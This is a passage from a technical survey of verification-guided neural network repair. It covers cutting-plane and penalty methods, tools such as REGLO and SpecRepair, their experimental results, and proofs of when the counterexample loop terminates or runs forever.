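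Given convexity and a strictly safe point, this method provably converges using any violated constraint, not just the worst one, so the verifier can stop at the first counterexample it finds. In the earlier one-weight example, the loop failed with slight counterexamples because each new weight landed exactly on the latest cut. The central method forces the weight past the cut by a distance that shrinks to zero only as U approaches the objective value of the best repair. According to the NEOS Guide's *Central Cutting Plane Methods*, efficient versions are also faster than methods that replace the index set with a grid, and they can stop early at a feasible solution.

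### How many rounds convex problems take

Mutapcic and Boyd tested several of these variants on a linear program with 100 constraints and 50 variables, which is about the number of last-layer variables for one output of an ACAS Xu network. The coefficients of each constraint could vary by about 5 percent. For comparison, they computed the true optimum with a separate exact method.

- With an exact worst-case search, the basic loop converged faster than with a search accurate only to 10 percent, but it collected more cuts per round.
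- With at most 250 cuts kept at any time, convergence was slower and more erratic, although the loop still reached the optimum.
- The regularised and barrier versions converged fast, and without any limit their number of cuts did not go much above 250.

In the barrier version, starting each outer problem from the previous solution cut the total number of Newton steps over 20 rounds from 622 to 124.

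They also designed an array of 40 antennas to ignore signals from unwanted directions even if each antenna is slightly out of place. The loop had a very good design after 10 rounds and reached a tolerance of 0.0001 in 20. With every antenna exactly in place, the robust design let through a signal of 0.205, compared with 0.0026 for the ordinary design. But the ordinary design was extremely sensitive to the antennas' positions, while the robust design never let through more than 0.212. A repaired network can likewise lose some ordinary performance in exchange for a guarantee.

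These problems suggest that when the outer problem is convex, the number of rounds need not be the main obstacle. However, they contain no neural networks, and their worst-case searches are much easier than a mixed-integer program over 300 neurons.

### REGLO

Fu, Wang and colleagues, in *REGLO*, apply robust convex optimization to the last layer of real networks. Their property is global robustness: if an input anywhere in a region changes by an allowed amount, the output may change by at most ε. Let Δz be the resulting change in the features and W the last-layer weight matrix. The requirement is

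‖W·Δz‖ ≤ ε for every feature change Δz that an allowed input change can cause.

The bias cancels out. The norm of a linear function of the weights is convex, so the weights that satisfy each constraint form a convex set, as do the weights that satisfy all the constraints.

REGLO repeats three steps:

1. Search for regions of inputs where the output changes too steeply. Any violation of the property implies a steep gradient somewhere between the two inputs involved, though a steep gradient does not always imply a violation. Within a region where no neuron switches on or off, the gradient is constant.
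2. Use a verifier to enclose the possible feature changes in each region between linear bounds.
3. Find the smallest change to W that satisfies the constraint in all the regions found so far.

A repair can make the gradient steeper in regions that were previously fine, so the search has to start again after step 3. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the region boundaries do not move, and a ReLU network has finitely many regions. Fu and colleagues use these two facts to prove that the full search ends with a network that satisfies the property. Step 3 always has a solution, since W = 0 makes the output constant. As in ProF, the bounds in step 2 may include feature changes that never occur, so the change in step 3 may be larger than the property requires.

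In the experiments on credit decisions and traffic signs, REGLO repaired 30 regions chosen by random sampling rather than by the full search. A verifier then computed an upper bound on how much the output could still change.

| Test | Target ε | Verified limit before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, all ages | 0.01 | 12.5 → 0.29 | 76.6% → 75.6% |
| Credit, ages 25 to 54 | 0.01 | 6.46 → 0.039 | 76.6% → 69.3% |
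| Traffic signs, class 0 | 0.5 | 232.3 → 7.6 | 98.1% → 97.4% |
| Traffic signs, class 20 | 0.5 | 240.2 → 2.3 | 98.1% → 90.9% |
| Traffic signs, class 40 | 0.5 | 246.4 → 4.1 | 98.1% → 96.0% |

The limits fell sharply, and attacks on sampled inputs found no remaining violations. But every verified limit is still above its target, so these runs do not prove that the networks satisfy the property. In both groups, the test with the lowest final limit also had the largest drop in accuracy. The loss on the credit data was 7.3 percentage points for ages 25 to 54, although Fu and colleagues describe the loss on that data as a minor 0.9 percent.

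REGLO did better on three small security classifiers with 7 to 25 inputs. All three repaired networks satisfied their properties, with accuracies between 93.1 and 98.6 percent. REGLO took 3 seconds to repair the classifier that detects covert cryptocurrency mining, compared with 139 minutes for a method that trains a robust classifier from scratch.

### When the features do not allow a good repair

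A global minimiser of the outer problem is the best repair only among those that keep the existing features. In the two-cut network, the output is a straight line between x = 1/2 and x = 1 for every choice of a, b and c. Suppose the property required a non-negative output only for x between 0.7 and 0.8, and the original outputs of −0.5 at x = 1/2 and −0.9 at x = 1 were both correct. The output at 0.75 is the average of those two, so raising it from −0.7 to 0 means raising at least one of them by 0.7 or more. A change in the first layer could move the bend closer to the inputs that violate the property and change the correct outputs less. A convex solver cannot find that repair because the first-layer weights are fixed in the problem it solves.

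The last layer may also have too few free weights to correct every counterexample. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs language classifiers with 768 features and two classes. Their last layer has 1,536 weights, but only the difference between its two rows affects the decision. As counterexamples accumulate, the cuts may leave no solution, or only solutions that spoil previously correct predictions.

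Changing the architecture makes it possible to edit earlier layers while keeping the repair problem linear. In an ordinary ReLU network, changing a weight in an earlier layer can change both the values that pass through the active neurons and which neurons are active. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* separates these effects by running two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active, and the second computes the output using that activation pattern. If only one layer of the second copy changes, the output at any fixed input is affine in that layer's weights, so repairing the layer is again a linear program. The result is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, and running it requires evaluating both copies.

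Hsu and colleagues keep the architecture and change the layer just before the last one, which has 589,824 weights. The activation function after that layer makes the constraints nonlinear, so the method replaces them with tangents, solves a convex quadratic program, and recomputes the tangents at the new weights. On a sentiment classifier, this corrected all 108 sentences in the repair set, but accuracy on other reviews fell from 98.2 to 91.4 percent. The method repairs individual inputs rather than whole regions. Because the tangents are approximations, the repaired network must be checked at the end.

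## Removing counterexamples by changing all the weights

When several layers change at once, their weights multiply each other, so the outer problem becomes nonconvex even for a single linear property. Repair tools then rely on local training or heuristic search. How much of the convergence theorem still holds depends mainly on whether the new weights satisfy all the cuts.

### Smaller changes, harder constraints

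Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. At the input (3, 4) its outputs are −2 and 2, and the repair must make the first output at least as large as the second. Let w₁ to w₄ be the changes to the first layer's weights and w₅ to w₈ the changes to the second layer's. The first output minus the second is then

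(2 + w₅ − w₆)·max(0, −5 + 3w₁ + 4w₃) − (2 − w₇ + w₈)·max(0, 2 + 3w₂ + 4w₄).

If only the last layer may change, the two maxima stay at 0 and 2. The repair needs w₇ − w₈ ≥ 2, so at least one weight must change by 1 or more. If the first layer may change too, lowering two of its weights by 2/7 (about 0.29) switches the second neuron off. Both outputs are then zero, which meets the requirement because ties are allowed. No smaller change works, because if every weight changes by less than 2/7, the first neuron stays off, the second stays on, and the factor in front of it stays positive.

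Allowing both layers to change reduces the largest weight change from 1 to 0.29, but the constraint now contains products of weights. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output at a fixed input is a polynomial in the weights. Its degree can be as high as the number of layers that change, which is seven for an ACAS Xu network.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) relates this to computational complexity. A change to an input is added to the computation, while a change to a weight multiplies the value that passes through it. That difference alone can turn a problem solvable in polynomial time into one that is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Repair is harder still in form, because the weights must work for *every* input.

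### Why a tangent cannot serve as a cut

An earlier example showed that a tangent can exclude safe weights for the network a·max(0, bx). Running the loop with tangents on the same network shows how this affects a repair. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the property requires outputs of at most 1, and the original weights (a, b) are (4, 3). The repair minimizes the squared distance from these weights.

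As long as both weights are positive, the worst input is x = 1, where the output is ab. The true cut is therefore ab ≤ 1. The closest weights that satisfy it are about (3.81, 0.26), at a distance of 2.74, and the loop stops there after one cut. With tangents it runs as follows:

| Newest tangent | Weights (a, b) | Output at x = 1 | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 12 | 0 |
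| 3a + 4b ≤ 13 | (2.68, 1.24) | 3.32 | 2.20 |
| 1.24a + 2.68b ≤ 4.32 | (2.77, 0.33) | 0.92 | 2.94 |

The loop stops because the last network is safe, but this network is farther from the original than the best repair is. The second tangent excluded the best repair, for which the left-hand side is 5.43. The final distance of 2.94 is therefore not a lower bound on the distance of other repairs.

Tangents are still useful inside the outer solver if it discards them after each step. Suppose the permanent list keeps the curved constraint ab ≤ 1, and the solver replaces its old tangent with a new one at the latest weights. The weights then move from (2.77, 0.33) to (3.67, 0.25) and then to (3.81, 0.26), the best repair. Hsu and colleagues' method for language classifiers also recomputes its tangents this way. This is a cutting-surface method because the permanent list has to contain the curved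 constraint itself.

Even with the true cut, a local solver may fail to find the best repair. The weights (0.42, 2.36) are another local minimiser, at a distance of 3.63. Halfway between the two minimisers, the output at x = 1 is about 2.8, so a straight path between them violates the cut. It doesn't matter here which one the solver finds, because both networks compute the same function, but in the earlier one-neuron example the worse local minimiser was a network that returned zero for every input.

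### What a local solution leaves of the theorem

Suppose training satisfies every cut in every round but finds only local minimisers. If the weights are explicitly bounded and the inner solver finds at least a fixed fraction of the worst violation, the first half of the convergence proof still applies, so every limit point is safe.

The second half fails, because J(θₖ) can now exceed the cost of the best repair. In the example, a solver that ends at (0.42, 2.36) returns a cost of 13.2, while the best repair has a cost of 7.5. A user who took 13.2 for a lower bound would wrongly conclude that there was no repair within a distance of 3.

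If training leaves cuts violated, the first half fails too. Training could then return the same unsafe weights in every round, and the verifier could return the same counterexample. The weights would converge, but to an unsafe limit.

### Stuck or impossible?

*SpecRepair*, the tool by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, turns the outer problem into ordinary training by minimising

J(θ) + Σ μᵢ·max(0, −g(θ,xᵢ)),

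where the sum runs over the counterexamples. Each penalty weight μᵢ starts at 1. After a round of training, the tool doubles the penalty weights of the counterexamples that remain and trains again from the current weights. It repeats this until none remain, and the published algorithm sets no limit on the number of doublings.

In a one-weight example where the run goes well, the cost is 8(w − 1)² and the cut is w ≤ 1/2. For penalty weights μ up to 8, the penalised cost is lowest at w = 1 − μ/16. Doubling μ from 1 therefore gives w = 0.94, 0.88, 0.75 and finally 0.5, where the cut holds and the doubling stops. The required penalty weight, 8, equals the steepness of the cost at w = 1/2.

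When training gets stuck, some violation remains however large the penalty weight becomes. Consider two networks, max(0, wx) and −max(0, wx), and require an output of at least 1/2 at x = 1. The first network meets this requirement if w ≥ 1/2, but the second never does because its output is never positive. For every negative w, both networks return zero at x = 1, so both have a safety value of −1/2 and a gradient of zero. A solver that starts at w = −1 and uses only nearby values and gradients therefore cannot distinguish the two networks. Increasing the penalty weight does not help, since any multiple of a zero gradient is zero.

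Restarting from other weights may solve the first problem, but no number of failed restarts proves that the second is impossible. A rising penalty weight doesn't prove failure either. Bigi and Tomassini tested their basic penalty method on a convex problem, where the theory guarantees that the increases end, and it still doubled its penalty nearly 11 times on average before it finished.

Boetius and colleagues provide a direct measure of how often this matters. They repaired 100 linear regression models from database indexes with three methods. Quadratic programming solves the problem exactly, so it finds a repair whenever one exists. Ouroboros, an older tool, adds counterexamples to the training data. The counts include models that already satisfied the specification:

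| Allowed prediction error | Quadratic programming | *SpecRepair* | Ouroboros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 | 58 | 30 |
| 150 | 97 | 94 | 77 |

With the stricter limit, 28 models had no repair. *SpecRepair* failed on 42, so at least 14 of its failures had a solution, and the penalty method alone gives no way to distinguish these from the failures where no repair exists. The outer problems are convex, so training can fail to find an existing repair even when there are no bad local minimisers.

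For property φ2 of ACAS Xu, by contrast, lowering the bias of y₁ always reduces a violation. The safety value is max(y₂, …, y₅) − y₁, so lowering that bias by 1 raises the safety value by 1 at every input. As long as the limit on the weights allows this, a penalty steeper than the cost cannot have a stationary point that violates a cut. A failed φ2 repair therefore does not mean that the specification is impossible. But lowering the bias far enough would make the system recommend "clear of conflict" everywhere, so the cost J is still needed to keep the network useful.

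This shortcut doesn't work when the network must be robust around images of different digits, because raising the bias for "3" makes an image of a 3 harder to misclassify but an image of a 7 easier to misclassify.

### Exact search over the weights

Goldberger and colleagues used a verifier instead of local training to search for weights. If only one layer may change, its inputs at a given counterexample are fixed, as in a last-layer repair. The changes to its weights can then be treated as the inputs of a new network, and an ordinary verifier can decide whether any change of at most δ satisfies the requirement. Bisection on δ finds the smallest sufficient change, up to a small tolerance.

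The method is exact only because it repairs a single layer, and it still takes a lot of computation. Each counterexample adds another copy of the remaining layers to the combined network, and the verifier's computation can grow exponentially with that network's size. The last layer is the easiest to repair because no hidden neurons follow it.

Goldberger and colleagues tried the full loop on one ACAS Xu network, changing only its last layer. They stopped it after several days, while it was verifying the third modification. The first two modifications each changed one weight and the third changed two, all by tiny amounts. The counterexamples were fairly far apart, which suggests the violation was not confined to one small region. When Bauer-Marquart and colleagues later ran the method on their ACAS Xu repairs, it reached the three-hour limit every time.

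*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) builds on this method to create 3M-DNN, the first verifier-based tool to change several layers at once. 3M-DNN splits the network at a chosen hidden layer and proposes new values for that layer's neurons. It then changes the first part to produce those values and the second part to turn them into an acceptable output, solving each as a separate, smaller problem. In a small example, this reduces the total weight change from 2.21 to 2.11.

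The size of the weight change is a nonconvex function of the proposed values, and infinitely many values could be proposed. 3M-DNN therefore searches a grid, either greedily or with Monte Carlo tree search, which also explores less promising directions. Any change it returns corrects the listed inputs, but it may not be the smallest change that does.

Changing two layers instead of only the last helped little on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 neurons. In 2,000 repairs of a single misclassified image, the largest weight change averaged 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with only the last. Accuracy differed by 0.03 percentage points. A single test with three layers ran for up to an hour and found a change of 0.25. Letting more layers change cannot make the best repair worse, so Refaeli and Katz attribute the large change to the much harder search. Their method also corrects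 only individual inputs, so a complete repair would still need to run it inside the exchange loop.

### Training all the weights

Penalty training is not exact, but it can change all the weights of much larger networks. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared *SpecRepair* with nRepair and DL2. nRepair sends inputs that violate the property to a modified copy of the network. DL2 adds logical constraints to the training loss but does not verify the result, so the comparison used a verifier to check its networks afterwards. The table shows successful repairs.

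| Repairs | *SpecRepair* | nRepair | DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (36) | 28 | 29 | 3 |
| MNIST, one image each (100) | 100 | 84 | 10 |
| CIFAR10, one image each (100) | 88 | – | 100 |

On ACAS Xu, the tools succeeded only on property φ2, which accounted for 33 of the 36 repair cases. One of the other three cases combined five properties. *SpecRepair* failed eight times, six because it timed out and two because the verifier could not decide whether the network was safe.

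nRepair succeeded once more than *SpecRepair* on ACAS Xu and was much faster, with a median of 10 seconds against 573. But its repaired networks agreed with the originals on only 87.6 percent of test inputs, compared with 99.5 percent for *SpecRepair*. It also changed the scores by a median of almost 2,000, compared with 0.1. Keeping J in the training loss evidently preserves much more of the original behaviour than removing the counterexamples alone.

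Repairs that cover more images reduce accuracy more. The MNIST network started at 97.8 percent accuracy, and *SpecRepair* reduced this to a median of 96.0 percent when it made the network robust around one image. With ten images per repair, all ten attempts succeeded, with a median accuracy of 93.1 percent. With 25 images, three of four attempts succeeded. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy instead rose from 58.6 to 69.6 percent. *SpecRepair* resumes training on the original data, so it can also improve a network whose training was incomplete.

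Zavatteri and colleagues retrain the weights without a separate penalty. For each counterexample, their tool finds the nearest allowed output and adds the corrected pair to the training data. In the two-neuron network introduced at the start, the input −3 gives the output 10 and the nearest allowed output is 0, so the tool adds the pair (−3, 0). It also samples more allowed points around this pair to speed up training.

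Ordinary training does not guarantee that the network will reach the new target, because the loss averages the errors over all the data. The nearest allowed output also tends to lie on the boundary of the allowed set, so a small error in the wrong direction leaves the cut violated. Zavatteri and colleagues assume that *some* function satisfies the property, and argue that a large enough ReLU network can then satisfy it too. But this assumption does not ensure that safe weights exist for a network of fixed size, such as those they test, which have 54 to 100 hidden neurons.

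Recent methods that offer guarantees tend not to train all the weights during the repair. ProF, for example, freezes the earlier layers before the repair. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, leave all the weights unchanged. They point out that fine-tuning generally provides no guarantee that a repair will end or even make progress.

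Their method, ReachECO, repairs controllers that divide a system's possible states into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. A verifier traces all the states the system could reach. If some are unsafe, ReachECO looks for other actions, going back to earlier time steps when the last one is too late to avoid the danger. It then changes the action only in the affected cells.

With finitely many cells and actions, there are finitely many possible repairs, and Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure ends. It may end without an answer, but any repair it returns is safe up to the time horizon the verifier checked. They repaired controllers for three simulated control tasks. The method does not carry over directly to an ordinary ReLU network, whose output can vary within each cell.

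### A theorem for stationary outer solutions

Bigi and Tomassini have proved a convergence theorem for a loop whose outer solver finds only stationary points. Let φₖ(θ) be the smallest safety value among the inputs on the list in round k. Their basic algorithm, in the notation of repair, has four steps:

1. Find a stationary point θₖ in Θ of J(θ) + ρ·max(0, −φₖ(θ)).
2. Stop if φ(θₖ) ≥ 0.
3. If θₖ violates a cut on the list, multiply ρ by a fixed factor greater than 1.
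4. Add the worst input for θₖ to the list and return to step 1.

This is close to *SpecRepair*, except that a single penalty weight ρ applies to the worst violation on the list.

The theorem assumes that Θ is closed and convex, that the input set is compact and that J and g meet certain regularity conditions. If the algorithm stops, it returns a stationary point of the repair problem, which by definition is safe. If it runs forever, there are two cases:

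- If ρ stays bounded, every limit point is safe and stationary.
- If ρ grows without bound, the theorem guarantees this only for limit points that satisfy a constraint qualification. Such a point is either strictly safe or not a stationary point of the worst-case value φ itself, so that φ still has a first-order direction of improvement within Θ.

The first case, where ρ stays bounded, builds on the part of the classical proof that establishes safety. The algorithm raises ρ only when training leaves a cut violated, so from some round onwards every network satisfies its cuts. The limit points of these networks are therefore safe. At each of these networks, the slope of the cost function balances the slopes of the cuts, and this balance carries over to the limit because ρ is bounded.

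In the second case, dividing the balance by ρ makes the slope of the cost go to zero as ρ grows. The slopes of the cuts would then have to balance by themselves, which the qualification rules out. The negative weights in the example with two networks violate the qualification because the safety value is flat there. Bigi and Tomassini acknowledge that their algorithm can get stuck at such unsafe points. They prove that ρ stays bounded if Θ is compact and every point in it satisfies the qualification. For φ2, the bias of y₁ ensures that the qualification holds everywhere inside a ball of weights, but possibly not on its surface.

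They also propose proximal versions of the algorithm. As long as ρ stays bounded, the proximal term makes the steps shrink to zero, so these versions can discard slack cuts even in a nonconvex problem, where the plain loop cannot do so safely.

One version also replaces a smooth cost J with its tangent, which does not exclude any safe network because J is not a constraint. In these versions, the outer solution can be just a stationary point, provided its objective value is no higher than that of the current weights. A training run can check this comparison of objective values directly.

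The numerical tests involved at most 50 variables, and the nonconvex problems had only two variables. On those, the best version took 0.8 to 2.4 seconds, compared with 11 to 33 seconds for an older penalty method. However, it used a global search method for the nonconvex outer problems, which is not practical for 13,305 weights.

### Why deep ReLU networks are not covered

The regularity condition that causes trouble is Clarke regularity. For a function h, the ordinary directional derivative h′(θ;d) is the slope on leaving θ in the direction d. Clarke's generalised derivative h°(θ;d) is, roughly, the largest slope in that direction at points arbitrarily close to θ. Formally, it is the upper limit of

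(h(z + td) − h(z)) / t

as z approaches θ and t > 0 approaches zero. The function is Clarke regular at θ if h′(θ;d) exists and equals h°(θ;d) for every direction d. Smooth functions and convex functions are regular everywhere.

The function max(0, w) is convex, so it is regular. Its negative, −max(0, w), is not regular at w = 0. Its slope is −1 to the right of zero but 0 just to the left, so its generalised derivative in the rightward direction is 0. The point w = 0 therefore satisfies Clarke's condition for a stationary point, although any step to the right lowers the function.

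With the sign convention used here, the theorem requires −g to be Clarke regular in the weights for every input. A deep ReLU network normally contains some neurons whose outputs raise −g and others whose outputs lower it. The second kind produces terms like −max(0, w), which are not Clarke regular at w = 0, so the theorem as stated does not cover these networks.

The inner solver often returns inputs that put neurons exactly at their switching points. This happens because the safety value is piecewise linear in the input for the usual properties, so a minimum inside the input set often lies at a bend. These cases therefore can't be safely ignored, even though the weights that put a neuron at its switching point are rare for a fixed input.

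This happens in the network y(x) = a + bx + c·max(0, 2x − 1) from the last-layer repair. After the first cut, its weights were (0.8, −1.7, 0.9) and the worst input was x = 1/2, exactly where the neuron switches on. If the first layer may change too, the neuron becomes max(0, px + q), with p = 2 and q = −1 at present. The violation at x = 1/2 then contains the term

−0.9·max(0, p/2 + q),

and the current weights lie exactly at its kink. The sign is no accident either. A strict minimum of the safety value at a bend requires the function to bend upwards there, so the violation bends downwards, which is the irregular case.

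This removes one step of the proof, which is that a point stationary for the listed cuts remains stationary when the other constraints are included. The algorithm may still work on ReLU networks. The theorem also assumes an exact worst input in every round and an exactly stationary outer solution. Ordinary training usually finds an approximately stationary solution at best, a case Bigi and Tomassini leave to future work.

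Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function removes the kinks the neurons introduce. If the property joins smooth inequalities with "and", −g is then a maximum of smooth functions and therefore regular. For φ2, which uses "or", −g contains −max(y₂, …, y₅) and can still fail to be regular where two scores tie.

Smooth activations also make the inner problem harder, because the mixed-integer encoding relies on the linear pieces of ReLU. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, the basic verification question is ∃ℝ-hard for networks with the usual sigmoid activations and NP-complete for ReLU networks. A smooth network may satisfy the theorem's condition on the cuts, but the theorem also requires the network's exact worst input, which is harder to find.

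## When the loop ends on its own and when it runs forever

The convergence theorem guarantees that the limit is safe, but a user needs a safe network after finitely many rounds, and a loop that runs forever never produces one. Whether the loop stops depends largely on where the worst inputs can lie. It must stop if they always come from one finite set of points, but it can run forever if they move whenever the weights change, even with exact solvers for both subproblems.

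### Converging slowly

Even a loop that reaches the optimal objective value can take far more cuts than the problem requires. *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (Turan, Jäschke and Kannan, 2023) gives an example with one variable and one input, in which the smallest feasible objective value is 8. Blankenship and Falk's loop starts at 4, reaches only 5.62 by the tenth round, and gets to 8 in the 28th, after 27 cuts. A single cut, from the input 2, would have given 8.

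The loop misses that cut because it always picks the constraint most violated at the current solution. Turan and colleagues instead search for the cut that raises the outer problem's objective value the most, and in this example their method needs only one cut. But they note that their method may also fail to produce a feasible point in finitely many rounds, so better cuts do not guarantee that the loop stops.

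### Safety values that are linear in the input

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop stops after finitely many rounds and returns a minimiser of the repair problem if the input set X is a polytope and, for any fixed weights, the safety value is linear in the input apart from a constant. When the property is a linear inequality on the output, this result covers linear regression models, linear support vector machines (classifiers with a flat boundary between two classes) and deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs. The cost J can be any function, and the safety value can depend on the weights in any way. In a deep linear network, for example, it contains products of weights from different layers.

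The proof is short. A linear function on a polytope always has a minimum at a corner, so the inner solver can return a corner in every round. There are only finitely many corners, so if the loop runs long enough, some corner x must come up again. Suppose the solver returned x in round j and returns it again in a later round k. The weights θₖ satisfy the cut from round j, so

g(θₖ,x) ≥ 0.

But x is also the worst input for θₖ, so g(θₖ,x) is the worst-case value φ(θₖ). The network is therefore safe, and the loop stops. Since stopping implies optimality, θₖ minimises the full problem.

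If several inputs tie for the worst, the solver may return one that is not a corner. In the linear case the loop still ends, because the tied inputs always make up a whole face of the polytope (counting corners and edges as faces), and a polytope has finitely many faces. When the same face comes up again, the new network already satisfies the cut from one input on that face. Its safety value is the same across the whole face, so all the worst inputs are safe and the loop stops.

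For the loop to end, the outer solver only has to return weights that satisfy all the earlier cuts. A tool that trains by gradient descent will therefore stop if training always finds such weights, although the result may be only a local minimiser. The inner solver can return any corner that violates the property, not just the worst one. That corner must be new, because the current weights satisfy the cuts from the old ones. The early-exit verifier kept the loop running forever on the network θ − x because it returned inputs inside the interval and never the corner x = 1.

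A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, so with five inputs the loop needs at most 32 cuts. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the bound is about 10²³⁶, which guarantees that the loop stops but doesn't help predict when.

*Sampled-Data Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control of Multiplicative Systems* (2026) uses the same argument to show that a cutting-plane algorithm in control engineering stops after finitely many rounds if the set of uncertain values is a polytope. The argument does not work for other compact sets, because they can have infinitely many extreme points, which are the equivalent of a polytope's corners. On the unit disc, for instance, the worst input for w·x + b is −w/‖w‖, which moves around the circle as the weights w change direction.

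### Safety values that are monotone in each input

The second result of Boetius and colleagues covers single ReLU neurons and linear classifiers, which they treat as single neurons with the sigmoid activation 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The input set must be a box. The safety value must be continuous and monotone in each input, meaning that if one input increases while the others stay fixed, the safety value either never falls or never rises.

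Whether a function rises or falls as one input increases may depend on the other inputs. For example, x₁x₂ rises with x₁ when x₂ is positive and falls when x₂ is negative. For a single neuron, however, the sign of each input's weight determines the direction.

A worst input exists because the box is compact and the safety value is continuous. From any worst input, we can reach one at a corner by moving one coordinate at a time. We move the first coordinate to its limit in the direction in which the safety value does not rise. The value cannot fall either, since it was already at its minimum, so it stays the same. We then do the same with each remaining coordinate, keeping the earlier ones at their limits. After at most n moves, the input is a corner with the same safety value. The rest of the proof is the same as in the linear case, where a corner must recur and the loop then stops.

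This theorem assumes that the solver prefers corners when inputs tie. The neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) on the unit square shows why the argument about faces no longer works. Its output is zero on the whole triangle where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, which is not a face of the square and has an edge that moves when the weights change. Boetius and colleagues call the assumption weak because the coordinate moves turn any worst input into a corner without a new search. In the earlier one-weight run on the interval [−B, B], preferring the corner also reduced the number of cuts from B + 1 to one.

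The box shape also matters, because on other shapes a function that is monotone in each input can have its minimum away from the corners. On the triangle with x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the function −x₁x₂ is monotone in each input and zero at all three corners, but its minimum is at (1/2, 1/2), the middle of the sloping side.

### Networks whose bends stay fixed

The corner argument also works for a deep ReLU network if repair changes only the last layer. The hidden layers divide a polytope of inputs into finitely many smaller polytopes, within which no neuron switches on or off. On each piece, the features and the scores are affine in the input, whatever the last-layer weights are. If the property is a linear inequality, or several joined by "and", some worst input lies at a corner of one of the pieces. Repair does not move these corners because they depend only on the hidden layers.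 An exact loop whose inner solver returns such corners must therefore stop.

This explains why the repair of a + bx + c·max(0, 2x − 1) ended after two cuts. Its only possible corners were 0, 1/2 and 1, so it could never have needed more than three cuts.

The termination argument does not cover property φ2, even when the repair changes only the last layer. This property joins its inequalities with "or", so the safety value contains a maximum of four scores. The worst input can then lie inside a linear piece of the network, at a point where two scores tie, and that point moves when the last-layer weights change.

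The two-copy networks in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* also have fixed bends, because the first copy determines the bends and repair leaves it unchanged. Boetius and colleagues note that repair with these networks is guaranteed to stop and to find an optimal repair, but only for two-dimensional input spaces.

### Repairing linear index models without a loop

When there are few corners, the user can write down the constraints for all of them at the start and solve one finite problem, rather than discovering the corners one at a time. Boetius and colleagues did this for the linear regression models in learned database indexes.

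Each index looks up keys in a sorted list of 190,000 random integers. A small neural network chooses one of ten linear models to predict the key's position. For every key a model handles, the specification requires its predictions at all inputs between the two neighbouring keys to be within an error bound of 100 or 150 positions of the key's true position. Each model has to satisfy about 19,000 such properties on average.

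The input set of each property is an interval. The prediction must be neither too high nor too low at each of the two endpoints, so four linear inequalities per key are equivalent to the original infinitely many constraints. A typical model gives nearly 80,000 inequalities in only two unknowns. The objective, mean squared error, is a convex quadratic function of those unknowns, so the repair is a single quadratic program.

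In the comparison described earlier, this method succeeded on 72 and 97 percent of the models at the two error bounds, ahead of both *SpecRepair* and Ouroboros. Boetius and colleagues allowed *SpecRepair* only two rounds and Ouroboros only five, so some of the failures may come from these limits, and the comparison is not evidence that loops fail to stop on linear models. *SpecRepair* also had to use gradient descent, whereas Ouroboros retrains each model with an exact formula. The round limits do not affect the quadratic program, which does not need repeated verification.

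### A network for which the loop never stops

Once the bends can move, exact solvers on bounded sets are no longer enough. The following network is a new example constructed to show this, not one from the repair literature. It has one input x between 0 and 1, and two hidden layers:

- The first layer computes max(0, x), which equals x, and h = max(0, θ).
- The second layer computes max(0, 2x − h), max(0, h − 2x) and max(0, h), which equals h.

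The output adds the first two neurons of the second layer, subtracts the third and adds 1/4:

y = max(0, 2x − h) + max(0, h − 2x) − h + 1/4 = |2x − h| − h + 1/4.

The network has 17 weights and biases, but repair may change only the bias θ, which must stay between 0 and 1. The property requires y ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 1. The original value of θ is 1, and repair minimizes |θ − 1|.

For any θ in this range, the graph of y is a V with its lowest point at x = θ/2, where y = 1/4 − θ. The network is therefore safe exactly when θ ≤ 1/4, and the best repair is θ = 1/4, with an objective value of 3/4.

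Suppose the current value θₖ is above 1/4. The worst input is θₖ/2, so the new cut is

|θₖ − θ| − θ + 1/4 ≥ 0.

If θ is at least θₖ, the left-hand side equals 1/4 − θₖ, which is negative, so the cut rules out all these values. If θ is below θₖ, the cut reads θₖ − 2θ + 1/4 ≥ 0, or θ ≤ θₖ/2 + 1/8. The cheapest remaining choice is the largest allowed value, so

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ/2 + 1/8.

The distance to 1/4 halves in every round. Starting from 1, this gives θₖ = 1/4 + (3/4)·2⁻ᵏ after k cuts.

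| Round | θ | Worst input | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 0.4375 | 0.2188 | −0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.3438 | 0.1719 | −0.0938 |
| 10 | 0.2507 | 0.1254 | −0.0007 |

Both sets are compact, the safety value and the cost are continuous, and each subproblem has a unique solution that the loop finds exactly. By the theorem, θ converges to the best repair, but the network is unsafe in every round. The earlier examples of endless runs on networks needed an unbounded input set or an early-exit verifier, and this example has neither.

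### Why no finite list of cuts is enough

The worst input is at a bend, and the bend moves with θ. Take a value slightly above the best repair, θ = 1/4 + δ. The output is then negative only for x strictly between 1/8 and 1/8 + δ. For any finite list of counterexamples, a small enough δ gives an interval that contains none of them. The resulting network is unsafe, but it satisfies every cut and has a lower objective value than the best repair, so the outer solver never returns a safe network.

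The tent between two grid points worked the same way, except that someone had to place it there, whereas here the outer solver finds the gap by minimising the objective.

Better counterexamples would not help. Even the cut at x = 1/8, the worst input of the best repair, excludes nothing, because the output there is exactly zero for every θ from 1/4 to 1.

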